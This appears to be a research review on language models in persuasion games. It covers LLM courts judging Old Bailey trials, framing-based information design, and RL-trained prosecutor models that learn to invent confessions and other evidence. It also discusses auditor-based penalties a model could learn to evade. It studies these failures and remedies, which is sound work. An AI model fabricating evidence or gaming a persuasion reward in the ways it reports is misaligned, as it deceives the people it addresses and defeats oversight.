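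If the prosecutor can't tell which judge he faces and the three are equally common, he should use the cautious scheme, which gets 43 convictions from each. The textbook scheme gets 60 from two of the judges and none from the third, an average of 40, and the most aggressive scheme averages 25. This would explain why Fréchette and colleagues found that senders did better when they were a little more truthful with human receivers than is optimal in theory.

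Cheng, Shen and colleagues base their case for varied receivers on theorems by the economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if the receiver always turns the same Bayesian posterior into the same distorted belief, the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff, as long as his payoff at each posterior is calculated from the distorted belief. They also prove that, among invertible distortion rules, none is better for senders than another in every game. For example, over-reaction helps this prosecutor but would hurt a sender in some other game.

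### Old Bailey trials as games

The games come from the printed proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which cover 1674 to 1913. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split each transcript into pieces of evidence, with a target of 8 to 25. It rated how strongly each piece supported each side and noted which pieces depended on others. The training set has 1,102 games.

One of the trials, held in January 1800, ended in a verdict of not guilty. Ann Griffiths testified that George Gowens had knocked her down and torn a twenty-shilling note from her hand. Under cross-examination, two of her witnesses said she had thrown a brickbat at his head, and an officer said she had been too drunk to attend the magistrate's hearing.

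In the game, the prosecution is the sender and the court is the receiver, with a prior of 0.5. The court sees the evidence in three batches, and after each one it states its belief in the defendant's guilt and convicts or acquits. It reads descriptions of the evidence but never sees Gemini's ratings.

Nobody knows which defendants were guilty, so the "correct" posterior is the one implied by the ratings. To check the ratings, Cheng, Shen and colleagues had 35 people review 435 pieces of evidence. The correlation between the original and revised ratings was 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defense. The researchers call this high agreement, but the reviewers started from Gemini's ratings and still adjusted the annotations for more than half of the pieces.

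### The order of the evidence

A Bayesian who has heard all the evidence reaches the same belief whatever order it came in. To test whether models do the same, a program rather than a language model revealed each case's evidence to the court in two orders, one beginning with the evidence most favorable to the prosecution and the other ending with it. The table shows how often models instructed to use Bayes' rule convicted after the first batch of evidence.

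| Court | Prosecution's best evidence first | Prosecution's best evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 31% |

After one batch, the two groups of courts have seen different evidence, so these gaps are not errors. A perfect Bayesian would also convict more often after hearing the stronger part of the prosecution's case.

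The third round is the real test of whether order matters, because by then every court has seen all the evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues report that all six models still depended on the order, even when they were instructed in the Bayesian prompt to combine all the evidence into one summary and check whether a different presentation would change their answer. The paper plots the remaining gaps without stating their size, so the large first-round figures shouldn't be taken as a measure of the bias.

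The researchers compare the pattern to motivated updating in people, who discount later evidence that conflicts with an early commitment. But they report that convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence, so the models didn't ignore the later evidence. Bayes' rule also requires a fall if the later evidence favors the defense, so only the gap that remains at the end supports their interpretation.

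A sender can't gain by changing the order of the evidence if the receiver is a Bayesian who will hear all of it. But when one of these models acts as the court, a prosecutor gains by presenting his strongest evidence first, and he gains more if the court may decide before hearing the rest.

### Do models follow the other rules?

Cheng, Shen and colleagues then gave the models the non-Bayesian rules and concluded that large models can follow them. Their evidence is mostly conviction rates, which are a weak test here. With a prior of 0.5, conservative updating moves a belief toward 0.5 and a β of 2 moves it further away, but neither moves it to the other side of 0.5. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not would therefore give the same verdicts as a Bayesian court.

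The models' verdicts did change. The conservative rule cut GPT-5's first-round conviction rate from 87% to 26% when the prosecution's best evidence came first. When that evidence came last, a β of 2 raised the rate from 22% to 40%. The drop under the conservative rule is consistent with a court that convicts only above 0.8, because a conservative receiver with χ = 0.5 can never have a belief in guilt above 0.75. However, the prompt for the conservative rule also includes a statement that the model's prior leans toward not guilty. This contradicts the equal prior in the case description and could by itself explain much of the drop.

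Some results don't fit the rules. For example, motivated updating raised Llama 3.3 70B's conviction rate in both orders, although it should make a court more hesitant to convict.

The researchers also compared the models' decisions with real verdicts. They fitted Grether's α and β and a conviction threshold to each of 446 court sessions, then gave the fitted parameters to models judging cases from ten of those sessions. Five models matched 5 to 9 percentage points more of the real verdicts with these parameters than with a prompt describing the judge's tendencies in words. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, matching 80% with the parameters and 71% with the description. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the equations than with the description.

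The comparison favors the equations because their parameters were fitted to verdicts from the same sessions, while the verbal descriptions distinguished only four types of judge. The parameters also describe "the judge", although juries played an active part in these trials.

### Training the receiver

Small models followed the equations poorly, so the researchers trained three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the belief that the assigned rule implied.

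The models were trained on a mixture of rules and then tested with more extreme parameters. About two thirds of the test cases used values inside the training ranges, although the paper calls them out-of-distribution. Only the χ values between 0.01 and 0.08 were new to the models. Llama's average error fell from 0.237 to 0.175, Qwen's from 0.266 to 0.170, and Mistral's from 0.280 to 0.232, an average reduction of 26.5%. An error of 0.2 is still large for a probability, since it could change a belief from 0.6 to 0.4 and reverse the verdict.

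Training on Grether's model alone also reduced error on Bayesian updating, from 0.30 to 0.08 for Mistral. But it made all three models worse at motivated updating, so it didn't teach them to follow equations in general.

Part of the improvement may come from learning to judge evidence as Gemini does, rather than from better use of the rules. The target beliefs depend on Gemini's ratings, which the models can't see, so a model that learns to match Gemini's judgment can also earn more reward. The paper also tested cases with interdependent evidence, which have no exact answer. On these, the correlation between Llama's beliefs and Gemini's rose from 0.09 to 0.47 after training, which fits this explanation.

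### Training the sender

Cheng, Shen and colleagues also trained the same three small models as prosecutors. GPT-5-mini played the court and was told to follow a particular rule. The prosecutor's reward was the court's final belief in guilt minus the prior of 0.5, so it could not exceed 0.5. Some prosecutors trained only against courts with Bayesian instructions, and others trained against courts given a mix of rules. The table gives the average belief change in 100 test games against courts given a mix of rules.

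| Sender | Untrained | Trained on Bayesian receivers | Trained on mixed receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

Mixed training produced 12% more belief change than Bayesian training for Llama and Qwen. For Mistral, the increase was 2.5%, well within the margin of error. All three senders beat an untrained GPT-5-mini, which averaged 0.406.

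The gap was larger with courts that used the parameters fitted to the real sessions. There, mixed training raised Llama's result from 0.257 to 0.440 and Qwen's from 0.204 to 0.344, but lowered Mistral's from 0.419 to 0.390.

The researchers attribute the gains to more adaptive presentation, such as stressing causal links and anticipating counterarguments. That may be right, but Llama and Qwen senders with mixed training also did better against Bayesian-instructed courts than senders trained only on those courts. Senders that had fully adapted to those courts should have kept the advantage there. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the mixture may just have helped the models learn faster.

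The receivers also differed less than their labels suggest. If a Bayesian's prior is correct, its belief changes by zero on average, whatever the sender does. But the Bayesian-instructed courts moved toward guilt by 0.43 to 0.50 on average, and Mistral's Bayesian-trained prosecutor made these courts almost certain of guilt in every game.

The conservative courts didn't follow their formula either. Their χ lay between 0.5 and 1, so under the formula their beliefs could rise by at most 0.125 on average, even if the evidence proved guilt in every case. The trained senders moved their beliefs by 0.25 to 0.29. These results therefore show that training against a varied set of prompts works better than training against a single prompt, but not how senders would fare against receivers who really update in these different ways.

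Telling a model to use Bayes' rule doesn't protect it from invented evidence. The paper includes games of MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which a con artist tries to get money from a mark who has $100. In one, GPT-OSS-120B played the con artist and cited a charity watchdog's report and a sponsor's matching offer, both apparently fabricated. A receiver with Bayesian instructions gave $20, then raised its donation to $30. In another game, a receiver with instructions to under-react gave $40 in each of the first two rounds. It then identified that the benefit in its payoff formula didn't depend on the size of the gift, and gave nothing.

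### Wording that shifts the prior

The non-Bayesian rules above describe how receivers respond to evidence. Wording can also change what they believe before any evidence arrives. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's choice between the same two responses to a disease outbreak depended on how the consequences were described.

*Information Design With Large Language Models*, by Paul Dütting and colleagues (September 2025), adds this effect to Bayesian persuasion. The sender first chooses a framing c, a piece of text that doesn't depend on the state. It gives the receiver the belief

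μ_c = ℓ(c),

where ℓ stands for whatever process turns text into beliefs. The sender also commits to a signaling scheme, and the receiver updates on its signals by Bayes' rule, starting from μ_c. The receiver is thus suggestible about wording but perfectly rational about signals.

In the courtroom example, suppose wording raises the judge's initial belief in guilt to m, while the true share of guilty defendants stays at 30%. The prosecutor can then call a fraction m/(1 − m) of the innocent defendants guilty. When m is 0.3, he gets the usual 60 convictions per 100 defendants. At 0.4 he gets 77, and at 0.5 he gets all 100. Bayes plausibility no longer limits him to 60 because it now applies to the judge's raised belief rather than the true share.

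### Why wording alone is the harder problem

Dütting and colleagues compare choosing the framing for a fixed signaling scheme with choosing both together. In their courtroom example, a small change in the judge's initial belief has a large effect under a fixed scheme. The prosecutor calls every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones guilty. (The paper's text swaps the two groups, but its result requires this version.) If 33% of defendants are guilty and the judge believes this, her posterior probability of guilt after hearing "guilty" is just under one half, so she acquits everyone. If the framing raises her initial belief from 33% to one third, she convicts about two thirds of all defendants.

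The sender's payoff thus jumps at certain beliefs, and a tiny error in predicting the effect of the wording can lose him his entire payoff. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical of any scheme with a signal that can occur in every state. They also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed scheme is NP-hard, even if the sender can predict the effect of any text perfectly. Even then, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best framing unless P = NP. If the list of candidate texts is short, the sender can try each one.

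If the sender chooses the wording and the scheme together, his best payoff no longer jumps, because he can adjust the scheme to each belief. In the courtroom example, that payoff rises smoothly from 60 to 100 as m goes from 0.3 to 0.5. But the scheme he uses is still sensitive to prediction errors, so he needs the same safety margin as a sender who is unsure of the receiver's prior. With that margin, small errors reduce his payoff only in proportion to their size.

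For the joint problem, Dütting and colleagues give an approximate method that matches the best possible payoff if the receiver tolerates recommendations up to ε worse than her best choice. Its running time grows like the number of states raised to a power proportional to log(number of actions)/ε², which makes it slower than a polynomial-time algorithm but far faster than one that takes time exponential in the number of states. The complexity of the exact problem is an open question.

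If the sender cares only about the receiver's action and can use wording to produce any belief, it should induce a belief that favors the action it wants and then reveal nothing.

### Selling houses and jackets

In practice, nobody has a formula for ℓ, so Dütting and colleagues use a language model to predict it. One model writes a framing, another estimates the belief it would produce in a described audience, and a third scores the text for factual accuracy. A linear program then finds the best signaling scheme for that belief. The first model receives the product of the sender's payoff and the accuracy score, then writes a new framing.

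In one case study, the sender is a realtor, Jeremy Hammond, and the receiver is a buyer, Henry, who likes hiking. The framing is the realtor's description of himself, and the signal is a recommendation to buy or not to buy. The model changed the realtor's description when the buyer changed. Lin, one of the paper's authors, notes in his slides that the model wrote sentences that were not in the realtor's profile and tailored them to Henry, calling Hammond a specialist in homes for outdoor enthusiasts.

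The other case study is about Himalaya, a fictional outdoor brand that wants to sell jackets to fashion-conscious shoppers. Each product is either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The slogan and product description are the framing, and the advertised discounts are the signals. The search starts from real text by the clothing company Patagonia, including its slogan "Build the best product." Claude Sonnet 4 arrived at "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." and GPT-5.2 at "Where style meets substance." Both models' text scored higher than Patagonia's, and Claude's scored highest.

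To test the predicted beliefs, the researchers showed 55 people pairs of the four product types and asked which type in each pair better described the brand's products. A statistical model turned their answers into probabilities. GPT-5.2's predictions for the Patagonia text were very close to those probabilities, and Claude's ranked the four types in the same order. But the participants were guessing how the target shoppers would see the products, and they judged only the starting text. Only GPT-5.2's predicted beliefs guided the search, so the higher scores may partly reflect wording that affects GPT-5.2's predictions more than it would affect people's beliefs.

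Under the printed payoffs, the brand would earn most if shoppers believed that every product was chic and durable, because they would then buy everything at full price. In the example, only 22.5% of the products are both, and 65% are functional ones that these shoppers don't want. Buying everything at full price would give them an average payoff of about −33, compared with 0 for buying nothing. The accuracy check might not prevent this, because its instructions allow subjective claims such as "stylish".

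## What senders learn when rewarded for changing beliefs

Dütting and colleagues multiplied the sender's payoff by an accuracy score when they had a model write sales copy. Cheng and You trained their 3B sender without such a score and had no list of facts to check its claims against. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains senders with a reward only for changing beliefs, in a game where every claim can be checked against a fixed set of evidence.

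### The training game

The cases are the Old Bailey trials that *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* turned into games. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and sees the full list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and sees only the case background and what the prosecutor writes. The prosecutor makes three arguments of about 500 words, and after each one the juror states its probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

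The prosecutor is prompted to reveal whatever evidence most increases the chance of conviction, with the instruction "Be honest about what you present." The juror is told that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that what it does reveal "is always true." The juror's prompt therefore describes a verifiable disclosure game, but nothing prevents the prosecutor from writing something false.

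The reward for a game is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third argument, and r_f is a score for using the required format. Truth doesn't enter into it.

Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose four attempts at one case against the stubborn juror end with beliefs of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.95. Leaving out the format score, the rewards are 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.85, and their average is 0.45. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.0, −0.4, −0.2 and +1.7. It then adjusts the model to make the text of the fourth attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. If the fourth attempt succeeded because it included an invented confession, the model becomes more likely to invent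 confessions.

### More persuasion and more fabrication

Training used 1,121 cases and lasted 100 steps, and testing used another 100 cases. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, which left the juror almost certain of guilt in nearly every case.

The prosecutors fabricated about one claim per game before training, despite the instruction to be honest, and more than six after training. Almost every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games after training against the neutral juror.

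One of the printed games shows how this happens. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge stood trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained prosecutor argued mainly from the real evidence, such as a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief rose to 0.45, but the juror said it still had no confession or eyewitness to the theft. To fill those gaps, the prosecutor invented a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from a public house in the second round, although the trial took place long before such video existed.

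The stubborn juror's prompt probably encourages this. The juror is instructed to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and to give little weight to circumstantial points. Many real cases contain nothing decisive, and in those cases a prosecutor can satisfy the juror only by lying. Lying works because the juror also believes that all the evidence it hears is true.

After the courtroom training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both also fabricated substantially more in two games they had not trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced both games. In one, a seller who knows up to five features of a house, such as whether it has a garage, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist with a few true and false statements about diet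 and exercise tries to persuade a patient to improve their energy levels. The nutrition result is narrow because its 28 games are different combinations of the same five statements.

### What counts as misaligned

Wei and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B audit each game for 42 persuasion strategies, of which they class 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts, including false information (fabrication) and misrepresentation (distorting an item in the evidence). The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority, and misstating the burden of proof.

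The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25% with training, far less than the number of fabrications did. Fabrication, misrepresentation and "belief coercion" increased most.

The categories are debatable. Belief coercion includes telling the juror which verdict to reach, which human prosecutors do routinely. The aligned list includes time pressure, priming and playing to confirmation bias. The misaligned list doesn't include hiding evidence that favors the defendant, so a prosecutor could hide all of it and still count as fully aligned.

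The fabrication count is better evidence than the strategy count because it depends less on these choices. The auditor compares the argument with the numbered evidence and counts only specific new facts, such as an invented witness, document, date or quantity. Its instructions exclude unjustified inferences, distortions of real evidence and doubtful cases, so the count may well be too low.

### Selection, coarsening and invention

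The law requires Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor to report whatever his investigation finds. Kamenica describes another model with the same equilibrium outcomes, in which the sender publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides how much of it to reveal in verifiable messages. In both models, the sender can influence the receiver by selecting or coarsening information, but can't invent findings.

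The list of evidence in the Old Bailey game resembles the second of these models, except that free text lets the prosecutor add to the list. The benefit depends on what the juror knows. Suppose the juror's belief is 0.45, and that genuine written confessions turn up in 40% of cases with a guilty defendant and 1% of cases with an innocent one. A juror who trusts the confession moves to

0.45 × 0.40 / (0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

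A confession that the prosecutor produces in every case carries no information, so a juror that accounted for this would keep its belief at 0.45. A juror that adapted would eventually discount all of the trained prosecutor's evidence, because it couldn't tell the real items from the invented ones. But Wei and colleagues kept the juror fixed during training, so it continued to treat the evidence as credible even though the prosecutor fabricated in almost every game.

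*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models the cases in between. A central bank reports on the economy, but with some probability a political leader replaces the official report with a message of her choice. A firm reads the report without knowing whether it was replaced. In one example, the official report reads "good" with probability 3/4 in a good economy and 1/4 in a bad one. If the two states are equally likely and the report is always official, the firm's belief that the economy is good is 0.75 after it reads "good". If the leader replaces half of the reports and always writes "good", that belief falls to 0.58. Official reports are therefore less persuasive when the receiver knows they might have been replaced.

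The reward adds to the problem because it doesn't distinguish correcting a mistaken prior from exploiting misplaced trust. As with the ratings in free-text debate, the average belief shift can be above zero only if the juror's prior is wrong or the juror misjudges what it reads. The stubborn juror's prior may well be too low for these cases, and part of the original rise of 0.49 may be a reasonable response to real evidence.

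Misplaced trust may be common among model receivers. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bozdag and colleagues titled *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

### Does fabrication cause the gains?

Belief shifts and fabrications rose together during training, but that doesn't prove the fabrications persuaded the juror. To look at individual strategies, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games from the 100 test cases. Some prosecutors received the ordinary prompt, some had to use one named strategy, and some received the full list of permitted and forbidden strategies.

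A simple comparison of games with and without fabrication could mislead. Suppose prosecutors fabricate in 20% of games about a strong case and 80% of games about a weak one. Fabrication raises the final belief from 0.85 to 0.90 in the strong case and from 0.40 to 0.50 in the weak one. But if the two cases have equally many games, the average belief is 0.58 with fabrication and 0.76 without, because most of the fabrication occurs in the weak case.

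To avoid this, Wei and colleagues subtracted the effects of the case and of the combination of model and prompt, both from the final belief and from the indicator of whether a strategy appeared:

ỹ = y − α_c − β_g and x̃ = x − α′_c − β′_g.

Here y is the juror's final belief, and x is 1 if the game contains the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The α terms stand for the model and prompt, and the β terms for the case. The adjusted correlation is the correlation between x̃ and ỹ. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the highest adjusted correlations of the 42 strategies. Logical appeal and anchoring, which the researchers class as aligned, also had positive correlations.

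The juror's belief tends to be higher when these strategies appear, but this doesn't show that the strategies raise it. The prosecutor sees the juror's belief after each round and may fabricate because the juror is resisting, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is. It may also announce that guilt is "over 90%" because the juror is nearly convinced already, which would make belief coercion look more effective than it is. The same model also plays the juror and labels the strategies, so its response to forceful text could affect both measurements. A direct test would delete the fabricated claims from finished arguments and show the rest to a new juror, as He and colleagues did with announced signaling schemes.

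Fabrication played a smaller role in experiments with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. For some of the models, they used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With two open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, a far smaller drop than in the courtroom.

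In the same experiments, the number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion. Telling one large model to use fabricated information also didn't make it significantly more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a byproduct of persuasion than its cause.

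That experiment was a mild test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and an extra invented statistic in a long political discussion matters less than an invented confession in a trial. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people would respond to fabrication as the juror did, and real jurors might also ask to see the note.

### Other audiences, other habits

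In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a smaller effect with a gentler form of training. Their models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and El and Zou trained it on the version most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of both versions.

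Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. For example, misrepresentation in Qwen3-8B's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the first method, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second. Both exceptions involved Llama 3.1 8B, whose social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and to 5.5% with the other.

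These rates are far below those in the courtroom game. One likely reason is that a single pass of training on choices between two messages puts much weaker pressure on the model than 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The audience also compared only finished messages and never told the writer what further evidence it wanted. In one case the gains did carry over to human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text 56% of the time.

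Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B against simulated receivers. Each receiver had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of being pressured, and became harder to persuade if the sender pushed or repeated itself. After every reply, the researchers asked a copy of the receiver three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. The reward combined changes in the answers with the receiver's final decision and another model's rating of the sender's strategy.

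The trained sender asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, then proposed specific plans and asked for a decision. Receivers fully accepted its proposal in 52.5% of 120 scenarios, compared with 35.8% when the sender was trained without the reward for belief change and 19.2% when it was trained with only that reward. The sender rewarded only for belief change made receivers more receptive but often failed to get a commitment.

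In MindGames, by contrast, o1-preview seldom asked the right questions in open conversation. The untrained Qwen3-4B also asked more questions early on, so training mainly added the concrete planning that followed. Liu and colleagues sorted the trained model's messages by purpose, which doesn't show whether it was more honest than the courtroom prosecutor. A message with invented figures would count as "evidence" just as an accurate one would.

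Even so, the two experiments suggest that senders learn to overcome whatever kind of resistance they meet. In the courtroom experiment, the juror demanded stronger evidence, and the prosecutor learned to fabricate it. In the other, receivers that reacted badly to pressure rewarded a sender for finding out what worried them.

### Deception or failure to notice

A prosecutor that invents a confession may know that the confession isn't in the evidence, or may have lost track of what the evidence contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, 100 halfway through and 100 at the end. They then asked the model at each of these stages whether each claim was true.

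They asked in two ways. In the direct version, they gave the model the case and the evidence and asked whether the statement was accurate. In the in-role version, they replayed the conversation up to the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor was "required to answer truthfully."

Models recognized fabrications from later in training more easily than earlier ones, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But when the claims were kept the same, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. They also accepted more in the in-role version. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication happens because the model fails to recognize that a claim is unsupported.

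The test supports this only in part. A model that rejects a claim when asked may not have noticed the problem while writing it, so a correct answer doesn't prove deception. Nor does a wrong answer in the in-role version prove confusion, since a prosecutor that was lying to the court would have reason to keep lying when the judge asked. The test also used only fabricated claims. If training made the models more inclined to answer "true", the error rate would rise even if they could spot fabrications as well as before. Including real evidence in the test would reveal such a bias.

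In its written reasoning on a forgery case, the model playing the prosecutor planned to add a handwriting expert, bank records and a witness as items 12, 13 and 14. The real evidence included an item numbered 11. The model wrote that the new items "would eliminate any possibility" of innocence. This looks more like inventing evidence to fill a gap than misremembering a list. But written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what produced the answer, and a few printed examples can't show how common either cause is.

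### Remedies during training

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutors a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. They also trained some prosecutors on 614 clean demonstrations, which were games where the auditor found no misaligned strategy. The demonstrations came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the change in misaligned strategies per game before any reinforcement learning.

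| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −45.1% | −16.4% |

These improvements faded once the researchers trained the models to change beliefs, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained better than the rest. In one game, a model playing the prosecutor with the longer prompt planned to make "no false claims or misrepresentation" and then invented a threatening letter. It dated the letter two days before the assault but also described it as coming a week before.

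The second remedy changed the reward:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 Σ x_k.

Here x_k is 1 if the auditor finds misaligned strategy k anywhere in the game. After 200 steps with this penalty and the longer prompt, misaligned strategies fell by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini added, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive than they would have been without it. Training on belief change alone had raised their belief shift by 76% and 132%, though from a different starting prompt. With the penalty but no demonstrations, it rose by about 27% and 26%, and with both, by 31% and 48.5%. The best combination reached a trade-off similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Wei and colleagues found the same general pattern with the larger Qwen3-14B and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror.

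The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because of its design. A prosecutor loses 0.3 for its first fabrication and nothing for any further ones in the same game. The invented confession in the worked example raised the juror's belief by 0.52, so it would still produce a net gain. The auditor already counts fabricated claims, so the penalty could apply to each one.

In the theft case, a prosecutor with both the penalty and the demonstrations brought the juror's belief to 0.82 after two rounds by citing the constable's discovery and the defendants' false denials. It didn't invent a confession, but it left out the testimony of Ackerman's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. The penalty doesn't cover omissions, so this prosecutor had gone from inventing evidence back to choosing which evidence to present.

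The third remedy trained the models to recognize fabrications. The researchers mixed invented claims and real evidence with altered and reworded versions of the evidence, so that a model couldn't rely on length or style. Both models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Models trained with the penalty became less misaligned without getting much better at recognizing fabrications. This weakens the idea that the prosecutors fabricate mainly because they can't tell what is in the evidence, although a model that can recognize fabrications may still fail to use that ability while it writes.

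All of these results depend on the auditor. Because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both supplies the penalty and measures its success, a prosecutor could score better by learning wording that the auditor misses. Doctoral students checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most verdicts are "not used". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. The students saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own. Their sample included untrained prosecutors and prosecutors trained with the penalty, but none of the prosecutors trained on belief change alone, which fabricated most often.

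### Rewarding what the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai and colleagues penalize a different outcome. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation:

(1/n) × (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖).

Here φ is the list of true facts, b₀ and b_n are the listener's beliefs at the start and after the speaker's n messages, and the bars denote the sum of the errors over all the facts. Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that it has one. If the seller invents a garage and the buyer believes it, her error rises by 0.5. If the seller admits there is none, her error falls by 0.5. If he says nothing and she infers nothing, her error doesn't change. A seller trained to minimize this measure therefore has a reason to disclose facts as well as to avoid lying, unlike Wei and colleagues' prosecutor.

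Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment matched their ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B as the seller in the house game. PPO with a reward for low misalignment gave the best results.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
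| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by 77.6%, which shows that training can reduce deception as well as increase it. The average reward also fell by a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe the effect on the task as insignificant. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues cut misalignment by about half and barely affected task performance. In the courtroom, the effect of clean demonstrations faded, which may be because the models there had later training that rewarded belief change alone, while the sellers did not.

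Instructing the models to be truthful was again unreliable. With the instruction, Gemma 2 27B's misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but Llama 70B's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

The published scores run from 0 to 1, although the formula can also give negative values. If the researchers rescaled its full range evenly, a score of 0.5 means that the buyer ended up as well informed as she started. The standard model's 0.49 would then mean that the seller barely changed how well informed she was, while 0.11 would mean that the seller taught her a good deal about the house.
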